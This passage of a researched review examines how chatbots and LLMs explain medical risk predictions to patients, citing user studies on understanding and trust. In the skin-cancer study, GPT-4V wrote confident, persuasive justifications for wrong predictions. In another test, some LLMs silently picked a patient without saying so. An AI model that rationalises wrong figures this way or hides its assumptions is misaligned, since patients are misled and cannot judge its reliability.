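The researchers also compared how well nine of the participants understood the interface with how well they thought they did. Eight understood the adjustable inputs better than they had thought. This measured whether they could follow the display, not whether they knew if its answers were true. Some couldn't tell whether the percentage was the chance of having diabetes now or of developing it later.

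The participant who had noticed the problem with weight would have trusted the interface more "if it did what I thought it was going to do". People are likely to question a result that contradicts common sense. They have less reason to question a chatbot that recalculates a smoker's risk as if the person had never smoked, because the risk moves in the direction they expect and only the size of the change is wrong.

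### Searching for a change that lowers the score

To produce a counterfactual explanation, software searches for a small set of changes that would change the prediction to the one the user wants, such as low risk instead of high risk. This suits a patient who asks "What can I do?", but the software selects changes that alter the model's output, whether or not they would help the patient.

*Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) gives two examples of bad advice that could come from a diabetes model. The software might recommend intensive outdoor running to an 80-year-old with a heart condition, or tell a young, overweight patient to exercise less.

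Researchers built a chatbot on GPT-4-Turbo to explain heart-disease predictions from a neural network trained on about 320,000 records from a US health survey. The system's search for advice could change only factors that patients can alter, such as body mass. The researchers also recommend fixed rules to catch illogical advice and a further check in which an LLM judges whether the advice is practical.

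More questionably, they recommend prompting the LLM to give causal reasons for each suggestion. The search may have found a change that lowers the score only because of a correlation, and an LLM can still write a convincing medical reason for it. The patient then can't tell that nobody has shown the change to work.

In the test, 34 people without technical knowledge of AI acted as patients. Of the 34, 28 found out why a prediction was high, 32 found ways to lower it, and 30 worked out the effect of a particular change. These tasks measured whether people could get the model's answers from the chatbot, not whether following the advice would help prevent heart disease. Among participants who had used chatbots before, 65% looked at the accompanying charts to check the recommendations, compared with 29% of those who had not.

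Rules that block absurd advice are worth having. They would not catch a suggestion to lose weight that promised twice the real benefit.

### Causal graphs and "is evidence that"

A more thorough remedy is to build a causal model, which usually starts with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow might run from smoking to heart disease, and another from weight to blood pressure. People have to use medical knowledge to decide where many of the arrows go, because the same data can often fit several graphs.

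A causal graph helps statisticians decide what to hold fixed. To estimate the effect of tablets, they should compare men whose high blood pressure was equally severe before treatment. To estimate the full effect of losing weight, they should not hold blood pressure fixed, because lowering it is one of the ways weight loss helps. A what-if recalculation that changes a single input holds everything else fixed in both cases. But if the graph leaves out an important common cause, the estimate may be wrong, and no one could tell from the output.

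*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to explain Bayesian networks in words. A Bayesian network is a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables pointing to it. When a user enters a fact about a patient, the network updates the probabilities of the other variables. It can reason from causes to effects or from effects to causes.

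The program finds the paths, called factor arguments, that lead from the known facts to the disease, and describes the strongest ones in sentences. It writes "causes" when a step follows an arrow and "is evidence that" when a step goes against one.

In the main example, a patient has an abnormal chest X-ray but does not have tuberculosis. The X-ray is evidence of either tuberculosis or lung cancer, so the absence of tuberculosis makes lung cancer much more likely. Describing the X-ray as evidence makes clear that it did not cause the cancer. A SHAP chart could show the X-ray and the patient's smoking as two bars pointing the same way, although only smoking is a cause.

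The researchers tested the explanations on 25 people who worked in computer science or engineering, and excluded four from the results. The other 21 gave the new explanations 4.1 out of 5 for helping them understand why the probability had changed, and gave a plain statement of the probability before and after 3.2. Nobody tested the explanations on patients, and the network was small and designed for demonstrations.

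The program's other phrases need more care. It uses "strongly more likely" for any rise of more than 1 in the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which includes a rise from 1% to 3%. It also writes "causes" wherever a step follows an arrow in its network, even if the person who drew the arrow had evidence only of an association. Still, "is evidence that" would improve explanations of biopsies and blood-pressure tablets, and a scripted chatbot could use the phrase without a network.

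### LLMs with a causal graph to work from

LLMs learn a good deal about causes in training, and developers can add to this by giving them a graph of causal relationships. *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed, 2026) tested whether such a graph helps. The graph contained 257 statements about heart disease and its treatment, such as "ACE inhibitors decrease blood pressure", many of them linked to sources. GPT-5.4 had to choose a treatment and explain the choice in 80 scenarios written for the study.

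GPT-5.4 answered each scenario with no graph, with general facts and evidence from the graph, with the graph's causal paths, and with both. The researchers scored 313 of the 320 answers; the other seven were missing. The third column gives the F1 score for how well GPT-5.4's causal steps matched the graph.

| Information supplied | Correct treatment | Match with causal steps | Unsupported claims |
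|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 94.8% | not measured | not measured |
| Facts and evidence | 87.3% | 0.58 | 25.9% |
| Causal paths | 80.8% | 0.81 | 19.2% |
| Both | 88.6% | 0.84 | 11.4% |

The fullest version of the graph gave the best explanations, but GPT-5.4 chose treatments most accurately with no graph. All nine of its errors with the fullest version came from ten scenarios that were designed to offer too little evidence for a confident recommendation. GPT-5.4 identified the lack of evidence, but when it had any version of the graph, its choice of treatment in these scenarios never matched the answer key. A doctor might call some of those answers sensible caution, and the researchers ask whether tests should score caution separately.

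The fall in unsupported claims is also less impressive than it looks. Any claim missing from the part of the graph that GPT-5.4 had received counted as unsupported, even if it was true. The scenarios and correct answers came from the same graph. The test therefore shows that GPT-5.4 can stick to a graph, but not that the graph is right or that patients would understand the answers. None of the scenarios asked it to explain a risk prediction.

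### Where the size of an effect should come from

A patient who knows that tablets lower his risk will probably ask by how much. In *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs can supply such numbers. They gave four models seven causal graphs, with arrows running from causes to effects, and asked how much each cause changed its effect. One graph was about cachexia, a wasting syndrome, and the others covered subjects such as household spending and stock prices. Each model analysed each graph 25 times, at the temperature setting that should make its answers most consistent.

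The three larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still gave different numbers from one run to the next. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was more consistent but less accurate. On the cachexia graph, Gemini's score for ranking the effects by size was the same in every run, while GPT-5.4's varied.

The researchers then added false arrows to the spending graph, one at a time. Most models' estimates got worse, but one false arrow cut GPT-5.4's error by more than half. An LLM that does better with a wrong graph is probably not using the graph as its developers intend.

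None of the graphs concerned heart disease or cancer risk, and the "correct" effects were estimates that other researchers had fitted to data. LLMs may do better on blood-pressure drugs, which appear in far more published trials. Yamaoka and colleagues still advise against using LLMs to estimate effect sizes in real healthcare, and the variation between runs alone is a good reason to follow that advice.

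People can instead choose the effect sizes from trials and store them with the risk calculator. Where trials are impossible, as with taking up smoking, they can use careful observational studies. Trials often report a relative reduction, which ordinary software can apply to a person's own risk. If a trial showed that a drug cut the risk by a fifth in patients like the untreated man, his 10% risk would fall to 8%. The chatbot could tell him that 2 fewer men in every 100 like him would have a heart attack or stroke over ten years if they took the drug, provided the trial's result holds for that long.

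A man who already takes blood-pressure tablets doesn't need a risk figure to know that he should keep taking them. A chatbot could tell him, "People on blood-pressure tablets get a higher QRISK3 score because they have had high blood pressure. The tablets themselves lower the risk, so it's important to talk to your doctor before stopping them."

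## What patients understand after using a chatbot

A chatbot might tell the 60-year-old man with an 8% risk, "Out of 100 men like you, about 8 will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years." The figure is right and the sentence includes the time horizon, but an hour later he might remember 8%, 18%, or only that the news was fairly good. The only way to find out what he remembers is to ask him. Many studies of medical chatbots instead measure how many people finished the conversation or whether they liked it.

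### How researchers measure understanding

In the simplest test, researchers ask the man to recall his risk, having decided in advance how close his answer must be. But he could remember "8%" and still think it is his risk for each year, or that 8% of his arteries are blocked. A better test is to ask him what the figure means, for example how many men in 100 it refers to, over what period, and whether it is higher than the risk of a healthy man his age.

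Researchers can also ask what he plans to do next. He has understood the most useful part if he knows that his risk is high enough to discuss a statin with his doctor, even if he has forgotten the number. Reciting the number isn't enough if he thinks his blood-pressure tablets caused the risk. Doctors and nurses often check understanding by "teach-back", asking patients to explain something in their own words. This reveals mistakes that a multiple-choice question would miss because its writer didn't predict them.

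Multiple-choice scores also include lucky guesses. With four options, someone who knows nothing has a one in four chance of being right. If *k* is the share of people who know the answer and the rest guess at random, the share who get it right is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4

so a score of 70% means that only 60% of people knew the answer.

Asking people whether they understood is much easier than testing them, but their answers can differ from their test results. The health professionals who found Samimi and colleagues' diabetes chat helpful were reporting perceived understanding. In the Waterloo study, which measured both perceived and actual understanding, most participants understood the adjustable inputs better than they had thought. Overestimating their understanding is more dangerous for patients than underestimating it, because someone who wrongly believes they have understood has no reason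 to ask a doctor.

A good study also needs a comparison group. Most people who use a hospital's chatbot also see a doctor or counselor, read a leaflet or search the internet, so if they know more afterward, the chatbot may not be the reason.

### Chatbots that teach about genes

The chatbots that researchers have tested most thoroughly with patients are scripted, and most of them teach people about genes and genetic testing. The review *Metrics Used for the Evaluation of Chatbots Providing Cancer Genetic Risk Assessment* sorted 14 chatbots by purpose. Six taught people about genetic testing before the test, and one did so before and after it. The other seven collected a family history to assess hereditary risk, and four of these also offered education or counseling.

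These systems usually use a family history to estimate a person's chance of carrying a harmful variant, which users could easily confuse with the chance of getting cancer. A woman with a 10% chance of carrying a BRCA1 variant doesn't have a 10% chance of breast cancer. Results from these chatbots are therefore only indirect evidence of how well people understand a disease-risk score such as SCORE2 or QRISK3.

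### Young people with an inherited cancer risk

AYA-RISE is the chatbot most relevant to understanding risk figures, because its developers tested whether users knew their own chances of cancer. It is for people aged 12 to 24 with an inherited syndrome that makes cancer more likely. Kamihara and colleagues designed it with young patients, their relatives and clinicians. They built it on Gia, a commercial genetics chatbot, and prepared content for nine syndromes. People wrote all its text, according to BiotechHunter's *Intervention For AYAS With Cancer Risk Syndromes*.

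In a pilot study, participants answered questions about their risk before a clinic visit and again after both the visit and a chat with the chatbot. The share who correctly reported their risk of cancer by age 30 rose from 40% to 60%. For lifetime risk, it rose from 20% to 90%. Average distress was 3.4 before and 3.6 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The pilot had no comparison group, so the gains could have come from the clinic visit. It was probably also very small, since the percentages would fit a group of ten. In that case, the improvement on risk by age 30 came from two people.

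A randomized trial now under way should give a better answer, because it compares AYA-RISE with a standard genetic counseling visit. BiotechHunter lists 115 participants and a completion date of December 31, 2026. One of the main outcomes is the change in knowledge of cancer risk and screening between a survey at the start and another after the clinic visit, according to MedPath, a clinical trials database.

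Comparing the two groups matters most for lifetime risk, which showed the larger gain in the pilot. If counselors already explain lifetime risk at the visit, young people in both groups will learn it, and little of that gain will be due to the chatbot.

Knowing the risk of developing cancer before age 30 is useful because some inherited syndromes cause cancer in childhood or early adulthood, and screening for them starts early. A 17-year-old also needs to know which scans to have and when, so the survey questions about screening matter as much as those about risk.

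### Equal numbers of tests, unknown understanding

*Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models* reports the main results of BRIDGE, a much larger randomized trial. The researchers searched the records of two American health systems, one in Utah and one in New York, for primary care patients aged 25 to 60 whose family history qualified them for genetic testing. None had had cancer, apart from the less serious types of skin cancer. Half of the 3,073 participants were offered a scripted chatbot that explained genetic testing, and the other half were offered the usual appointment with a genetic counselor.

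The two groups were about equally likely to use the service they were offered and to complete a genetic test. BRIDGE was an equivalence trial, which sets a stricter standard than failing to find a difference. Researchers decide beforehand how large a difference they would accept, then check that the whole margin of error falls within that limit. With a limit of 5 percentage points, a difference of 1 point would count as equivalent if the margin of error ran from −2 to 4, but not if it ran from −7 to 9.

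Kimberly Kaphingst, one of the investigators, said in ecancer's *Can chatbots help with genetic testing for cancer risk* that the aim was to find another way of offering genetic services with similar outcomes, and that the chatbot gave many people enough information. It was enough for them to decide about a test, but two groups can be equally likely to take a test even if one understands it much better, because some people agree after weighing the consequences and others agree because the hospital offered it.

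The National Cancer Institute's *Testing an Enhanced Digital Delivery Model for Inherited Cancer Genetic Testing* describes a trial of a genetics chatbot for adults aged 18 to 39 who have had cancer. The trial is now recruiting and is mainly meant to increase the use of genetic counseling and testing.

### Four people who opened the risk figures

In *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services*, Yi, Kaiser-Jackson and colleagues (2025) analyzed how people in BRIDGE's chatbot group used the chat. The hospitals invited 1,554 people, and the researchers had usable transcripts for 468 who started the chat. Of these, 391 reached the end. Most of those who dropped out did so before seeing any information about genetics.

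The chat began with a video from a genetic counselor and a few questions about the user's children and siblings. It then showed everyone the same core text, which covered what a counselor would say before a test. At nine points, users could tap to read more about a topic or move on.

| Topic | People who chose to read more (of 391) |
|---|---|
| Basics of genetics and cancer | 302 |
| Ways to lower risk | 120 |
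| Genes in the test | 111 |
| Why their medical record made them eligible | 110 |
| Types of result | 26 |
| What a positive result means | 10 |
| What a gene mutation is | 6 |
| Cancer risk percentages | 4 |
| Why the risk is a range | 0 |

Only four people opened the page of risk percentages, and nobody opened the explanation of why those percentages are given as a range. Only three looked at any of the optional examples of risks for colon, ovarian and pancreatic cancer. If a chatbot puts the figures, or their uncertainty, behind a "read more" button, almost everyone will probably miss them.

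Patients may still care about the size of their risk. None of these people had a test result yet, and most would never be in the situation the percentages described. They may also have felt that the core text had told them enough. People who have just learned that they carry a variant might well behave differently.

At the end, the chatbot asked the 391 people whether they wanted to go ahead with a test; 315 said yes, 68 were unsure and 8 said no. People who had opened three or more extra topics had about a third of the odds of saying yes of those who had opened none. People who had typed their own question had a little under half the odds of those who had not. Yi and colleagues could no longer rule out chance for either difference when they also accounted for race and ethnicity, which meant leaving out 34 people whose records lacked that information.

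If the pattern is real, reading more may have made people more cautious, or people who were already hesitant may have looked for more information. Either way, a designer who judged the chatbot by how many users agreed to a test would have a reason to discourage questions, even though the people asking them may have been thinking hardest about the decision.

Forty-one people typed 62 questions, most often about the cost of the test and whether insurance would pay. One asked how a mutation would change their medical care. The transcripts show what people asked and tapped, but nobody tested what they had learned. Only 391 of the 1,554 people invited, about a quarter, finished the chat, and most of those who used it were white women who preferred English.

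### Rosa and newly diagnosed patients in Norway

Rosa, a Norwegian chatbot about hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, lets users type questions freely. Its software matches each question to an answer that genetic counselors and geneticists have prepared. Rosa is therefore a scripted chatbot too, even though its users don't choose from a menu.

Siglen, Vetti and colleagues (2025) studied the Rosa chatbot among people who had just learned that they had cancer, in *Patients' and healthcare professionals' experiences with implementing the Rosa chatbot*. Between December 2023 and May 2024, hospitals in western Norway invited 335 of these patients to use Rosa alongside the usual information about genetic testing. The researchers interviewed seven of the patients who used Rosa and ten health professionals.

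The patients found Rosa useful and trustworthy, and some described information that had helped them. One had believed that a harmful BRCA variant could come only from the mother, and learned from Rosa that it is just as likely to come from the father. This is useful for a family to know, but the evidence that the patient learned it is their own account, because nobody tested the patients' knowledge.

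Patients also liked being able to choose what to read. Several had been too overwhelmed after their diagnosis to take in much information, and the chatbot let them come back later or avoid subjects that frightened them. Satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for tested understanding. A patient can be very pleased with a chatbot that helped them avoid the facts about their risk, and may have been right to wait, but would still score low on a test of those facts.

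The professionals had some reason to worry that patients might misunderstand digital information and have less contact with staff. Users asked Rosa 1,140 questions during the study. It replied that it did not understand 152 of them, and it answered the wrong question 74 times, or about once in every 15 replies. Users who are told "I don't understand" know to look elsewhere, but they may not notice when a well-written answer addresses a different question. Having experts write every sentence does not solve this problem.

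In an earlier study, healthy people at risk of hereditary cancer used Rosa and got mismatched answers much less often than the cancer patients did, at a rate of 1.8%. Sixteen of them gave interviews for *Evaluation of the Rosa Chatbot Providing Genetic Information to Patients at Risk*. Siglen and colleagues explain that the cancer patients asked more about treatment, surgery and prognosis, which the script did not cover. A chatbot's accuracy therefore depends on who uses it, and a test with healthy volunteers can overestimate how well it will serve people who are ill.

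The interviews probably give a favorable picture. The researchers left out two patients, both over 70, because they had not used Rosa. The remaining seven were aged 28 to 57, and only one had received a positive genetic result. The study therefore provides little evidence about older patients or about people who have to act on what they read.

### When people describe their own symptoms to an LLM

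The clearest evidence that an LLM's knowledge does not automatically reach its users is a randomized experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine being the patient in written medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had set the correct answers. Some participants used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

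When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. People who used the same LLMs did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

In the transcripts, some users left out important symptoms. The LLMs often suggested a relevant condition along with others, but users did not always pick it out. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of a brain hemorrhage, and the LLM told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency help.

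All three models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. More medical knowledge would not have helped much with naming conditions, since the models already named them almost every time when given the full description. The models would have needed to ask for missing details and make the most important point hard to overlook. Some newer chatbots may do this, but only tests with real users can show how well.

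The scenarios required an immediate decision about symptoms, and none involved interpreting a ten-year risk. A risk figure may be easier to pass on, because the chatbot can give it as a single number in its first sentence. It may also be harder to use, because a person with an 8% risk of heart attack or stroke may feel perfectly well, unlike someone with a headache, who knows that something is wrong.

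### Why doctors' ratings are not enough

Researchers often evaluate a chatbot by asking specialists to score its answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. This is inexpensive, and doctors are much better than patients at spotting a false statement. *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs*, which covers young people with melanoma, reports that answers from three chatbots often focused on sun protection as a way to prevent the cancer from returning. That advice does not apply to some patients, particularly those with darker skin. The study's researchers note that they inferred the possible harms from the answers and did not measure them in patients.

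An expert's high rating of a chatbot's explanation does not show that a patient will understand it. Suppose a chatbot tells a man, "Your risk over the next ten years is 8%. For men your age with no risk factors it is about 5%, and a statin would lower yours to about 6%." A cardiologist could fairly give this full marks, but the cardiologist already knows what a ten-year risk is, reads to the end and can tell which of the three numbers matters most. The man may remember 5% because it was the most comforting number, or mistake 6% for his present risk and decide he doesn't need the drug.

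Doctors can't reliably judge whether an explanation will be clear to patients, because experts find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know. Readability formulas are also a poor test of understanding, because they mostly measure the length of words and sentences. They give "your risk has doubled" an excellent score, even though it doesn't tell patients what their risk was before or is now.

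Doctors also usually rate answers to questions that researchers have written, with all the relevant facts included. Such ratings can miss problems that arise when people use the chatbot themselves. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, LLMs tested alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, nearly three times the rate among the people who used them. Tests in which another LLM played the patient did not reliably predict how real users would do.

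A high rating is still useful, because patients can't learn the right figure from a wrong answer. It is a reason to test the chatbot with patients next.

### A chat assistant and a dashboard compared

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared an assistant that answered typed questions about a heart-disease model with a dashboard that explained the same model through charts and sliders. Both used the same feature attributions, what-if recalculations and counterfactual explanations, so any difference in results should have come from how people got the information.

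The assistant used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to interpret the user's question, choose which analysis to run and write a sentence about what it was going to do. Ordinary software then ran the analysis and displayed the result in a prewritten template. The LLM did not receive the result or explain it, so it could not misquote a number.

The researchers excluded five of the ten participants because their answers showed signs of improper AI use or other cheating to get the payment. The other five were health workers or students, including a radiotherapist and a final-year medical student. None took part as a patient. Each person used the assistant to answer six questions and the dashboard to answer six similar ones about different patients.

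All five participants correctly reported a patient's prediction and the effect of changing one input, whichever tool they used. Their answers differed most between tools when they had to identify the factor that contributed most to one patient's prediction. With the assistant, four of the five correctly named the patient's resting blood pressure. With the dashboard, all five instead named the factor that mattered most across all patients, because the charts for one patient and for the whole model were next to each other. This mistake could mislead a patient who wants to know what to change, since the factor that matters most across all patients may not apply to them.

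The assistant led one participant to make a different mistake. When the researchers asked which model made the predictions, the participant named Gemini. The predictions came from a decision tree, a simple model that sorts patients by a series of questions, and its accuracy was 80%. Someone who thinks Gemini made the prediction will judge it by what they know of Gemini, which is irrelevant to the decision tree. If a person with health training can make this mistake, patients probably can too. A chatbot could make the mistake less likely by writing "the QRISK3 calculator estimates" instead of "I estimate".

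The participants also rated how well they understood each system, typically scoring the assistant two points higher than the dashboard on a five-point scale. Nobody scored it lower, and the participant with the most clinical experience rated the two equally. Higher perceived understanding went with better answers to the question about one patient, but not with a clear idea of where the prediction came from. Participants trusted both tools about equally. With only five participants, these results are tentative. All three who gave interviews wanted a combination of the two tools.

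Barbu and colleagues also tested six LLMs on 343 conversation turns to see whether they chose the right analysis. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was right 87% of the time overall, but in only 2 of 15 cases where the request conflicted with something earlier in the conversation. When a question did not specify a patient, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes picked one without saying so. A user could understand the resulting explanation and still be wrong about the patient they had in mind, because the explanation described a different one. A test of understanding should therefore compare what people believe with the facts about the patient, not only with what the chatbot displayed.

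The heart-disease model was built to detect disease that a patient already has, so the participants never had to interpret a ten-year risk. The earlier test of a GPT-4-Turbo chatbot, in which people acted as heart patients, didn't measure whether they understood that kind of risk either. To test whether people understand a future risk, researchers would need to give them a figure such as 8%, close the chat and ask some days later how many people in 100 it refers to, over how many years, and what they have decided to do about it.

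## How much people trust the explanation, and whether they should

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude toward a system, from reliance, which is acting on what it produces. A man can understand that his ten-year risk is 8% and still not believe it. He can also believe it and do nothing, or see his doctor about a statin despite having doubts. Besides trust, reliance depends on how confident people are in their own judgment and whether they have anyone else to ask, so someone who gets a worrying test result at midnight may follow a chatbot they don't much trust.

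The more people trust a chatbot, the more likely they are to act on its figures, whether those are right or wrong. Following a wrong figure is called over-reliance. If 80 in 100 people act on a correct figure and 75 in 100 act on a wrong one, their trust is high but hardly depends on whether the chatbot is right. The aim is to widen the gap between those two numbers.

### Explanations that persuade people of wrong answers

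*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, tested whether explanations widen the gap. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an image-recognition model, which was right about ten of them and wrong about two.

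Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence. Some people saw only these, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar photographs with the same label, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an LLM that can process images. The table shows how the help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Help | Model right | Model wrong | All 12 photographs |
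|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

LLM explanations helped most when the model was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. They came out ahead overall because the model was right five times in six:

(10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) ≈ 7.7

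If people reacted the same way to a less accurate model, the gains and losses would cancel out at an accuracy of about 61%.

None of the three explanations both increased the gain and reduced the loss, as an explanation that helped people spot errors would. The gain is about 0.6 times the loss in every row, so the explanations seem mainly to have made people follow the model more often. The differences in overall accuracy between the four kinds of help could be due to chance. The extra harm from LLM explanations when the model was wrong was only just statistically significant.

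GPT-4V had to justify whatever the image model had predicted. When the model mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match, a standard warning sign. It rarely invented features, but it often cited ones that were unclear or only partly present. Poor explanations were persuasive too. When the prediction was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar photographs was clearest among explanations that dermatologists had rated as low quality. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people were also more confident in their wrong answers after LLM help.

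A chatbot that explains a risk calculator's output has much the same task as GPT-4V had here. It can give good medical reasons for a figure calculated from a misread blood pressure. GPT-4V dates from 2023, and the researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. A newer LLM might detect more of the errors, but only if its developers allow it to flag problems with the figure it has to explain.

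### Doctors who resisted the advice

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph, with up to three guesses. Without the model, their first guess was right 11.5% of the time. The model's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with an LLM explanation, though chance could explain that difference. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy.

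The researchers conclude that expertise protects people from bad advice. They also gave the task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the model more than the doctors did. But doctors who are right only 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, and they also ignored a lot of good advice. With help, their first guess was right about 33% of the time, while copying the model would have scored about 79%. The right answer was among their three guesses about 60% of the time, so many doctors probably listed the model's suggestion without putting it first.

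One proposed way to reduce deference to the AI is to have people answer before they see its prediction. The researchers counted people as deferential if they misjudged every photograph that the model misjudged. Seeing the prediction first raised the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 points on average, which could be chance, and the share of deferential doctors by 19 points when an LLM explained the prediction. But each person saw only two or three photographs that the model misjudged, so some people who ignored the model would also have counted as deferential. Final accuracy was about the same in either order.

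Asking people to form their own opinion first may suit risk estimates even less. Anyone can look at a mole and form an opinion, but few people can work out their own ten-year risk, and a bad first guess could make the correct figure harder to accept.

### Accuracy, tone and disclaimers

In *But it sounded confident* (2026), Denecke and Gabarron looked at what makes people trust a chatbot's medical advice. In August 2025 they showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 AI-written exchanges about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and fever in children. Ten of the answers were accurate, seven included a disclaimer, and eight had a confident tone while the rest were tentative.

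Accuracy had the largest effect on trust, which was about 2 points lower on a seven-point scale when the answer was inaccurate. But some errors were much harder to spot than others. Only 11% of people accepted advice to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous, while 36% accepted eye strain or dehydration as the explanation for a headache with disturbed vision.

The tone of the answers made little difference, and people barely noticed it. When rating how confident the accurate answers sounded, they gave an average of 5.4 out of 7 to those written to sound confident and 5.3 to those written to sound tentative. The inaccurate answers averaged about 4, so people may have taken "confident" to mean something like "convincing". Wording such as "your risk is probably about 5%" may therefore fail to convey that the figure is uncertain, which is another reason to give a range.

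The effect of the disclaimers is unclear. After answers with a disclaimer, 50% to 89% of people said they would seek a second opinion, compared with 41% to 88% after answers without one. The 89% was for the heartburn advice, and people probably wanted a second opinion because the advice was so bad.

The survey can't isolate the effect of any one feature, because Denecke and Gabarron did not vary the features independently and everyone saw the answers in the same order. The researchers also decided which answers were accurate without having a clinician check, and they measured only what people said they would do.

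An earlier study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), found that people who did not know the source of an answer trusted low-accuracy AI responses about as much as doctors' responses. The errors may have been less obvious, as errors in risk figures usually are. For example, the man in Portugal whose estimated risk fell from 11% to 7% because his blood pressure reading was missing knew nothing about his body that would contradict the lower figure.

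Disclaimers may also be disappearing. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of LLM answers to medical questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. Denecke and Gabarron cite other research that found them in 70% to 100% of answers, so the rate probably depends on the questions and on what counts as a disclaimer.

### Warnings that lower trust in everything

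Many chatbots display a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", below the conversation. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller warning works better. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups, one of which saw only the usual warning. The other four groups read a series of cards, each describing a risk of LLMs and giving an example of a bad answer. The cards covered either LLM risks in general or risks specific to health, and two of the four groups also read about how LLMs work and why that causes these problems. Everyone then saw the same five health conversations, with answers written by GPT-5.2.

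Average trust in LLMs for health information was 2.73 out of 5 among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who did not. This is a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (Cohen's *d* = −0.45), which means that about two-thirds of the comparison group trusted LLMs more than the average person who read the cards did. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. It is unclear whether explaining how LLMs work lowered it further.

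The cards did not make people more confident overall about deciding when to use an LLM for health questions. Confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Only people who did well on a two-question test of AI knowledge seemed to gain confidence from the cards. Many people wrote that they should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

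The experiment doesn't show whether anyone made better decisions, because participants never had to decide whether to follow a right or wrong answer. The lower trust could be healthy caution or an unwillingness to use good information. Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad either, since among people who saw only the usual line, those who knew least about LLMs trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them.

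A general warning about LLMs gives readers as much reason to doubt correct figures as incorrect ones. A warning about a specific figure, such as a note that the chatbot assumed a blood pressure, can be more selective. Ordinary software can add this kind of warning whenever an input is missing. Orson Xu, who led the skin study, similarly argues in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that a good health AI should sometimes tell users not to rely heavily on its answer.

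### How people with cancer use chatbots

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* (Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 patients in Türkiye in July 2026. All had learned within the past six months that they had cancer, and had used a chatbot since. They often turned to the chatbot after a test result appeared in their online records but before a doctor had explained the result. One woman learned she had breast cancer by uploading her biopsy report to a chatbot.

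Some chatbot answers brought patients relief while they waited, but lasting reassurance came mostly from the doctor's explanation. Other answers were frightening. One woman lay awake until morning after reading one, and she stopped asking chatbots about illness once her doctor had reassured her.

The patients checked chatbots' answers against what their doctors told them, and one patient used ChatGPT more after its answers had repeatedly matched her doctor's. This is a sensible way to build trust, but a chatbot that correctly explains the terms in a pathology report may still be bad at calculating risk. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, people often treated agreement between an AI and a doctor as independent confirmation. For a risk estimate, the two may agree only because both entered the same outdated cholesterol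 reading into the same calculator.

To check a chatbot's explanation with a doctor, patients also have to tell the doctor they used one. Some of the Turkish patients did not mention it because they feared being judged. One man who did mention it said his doctor threw the paper down in front of him and told him to let ChatGPT examine him.

*Evaluation of Cancer Survivors' Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools* (Khairat, Mehraby and colleagues, 2025) reports similar views among 21 American survivors of breast or prostate cancer in late 2024. All of them preferred to ask a health professional about their cancer. They generally saw no need to check answers about minor matters, such as a small side effect, and they were less likely to check an answer that cited evidence. Trusting citations without opening them could be a mistake, as one participant had seen an AI tool cite invented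 authors and journals.

People may sound more careful in interviews than they are. The interviewer in Türkiye was an oncologist who treated some of the patients, and the American study did not require people to have used a chatbot. Cancer patients also see their doctors often, whereas a healthy man who asks a chatbot about his heart may have no appointment coming up, so he may never check the answer.

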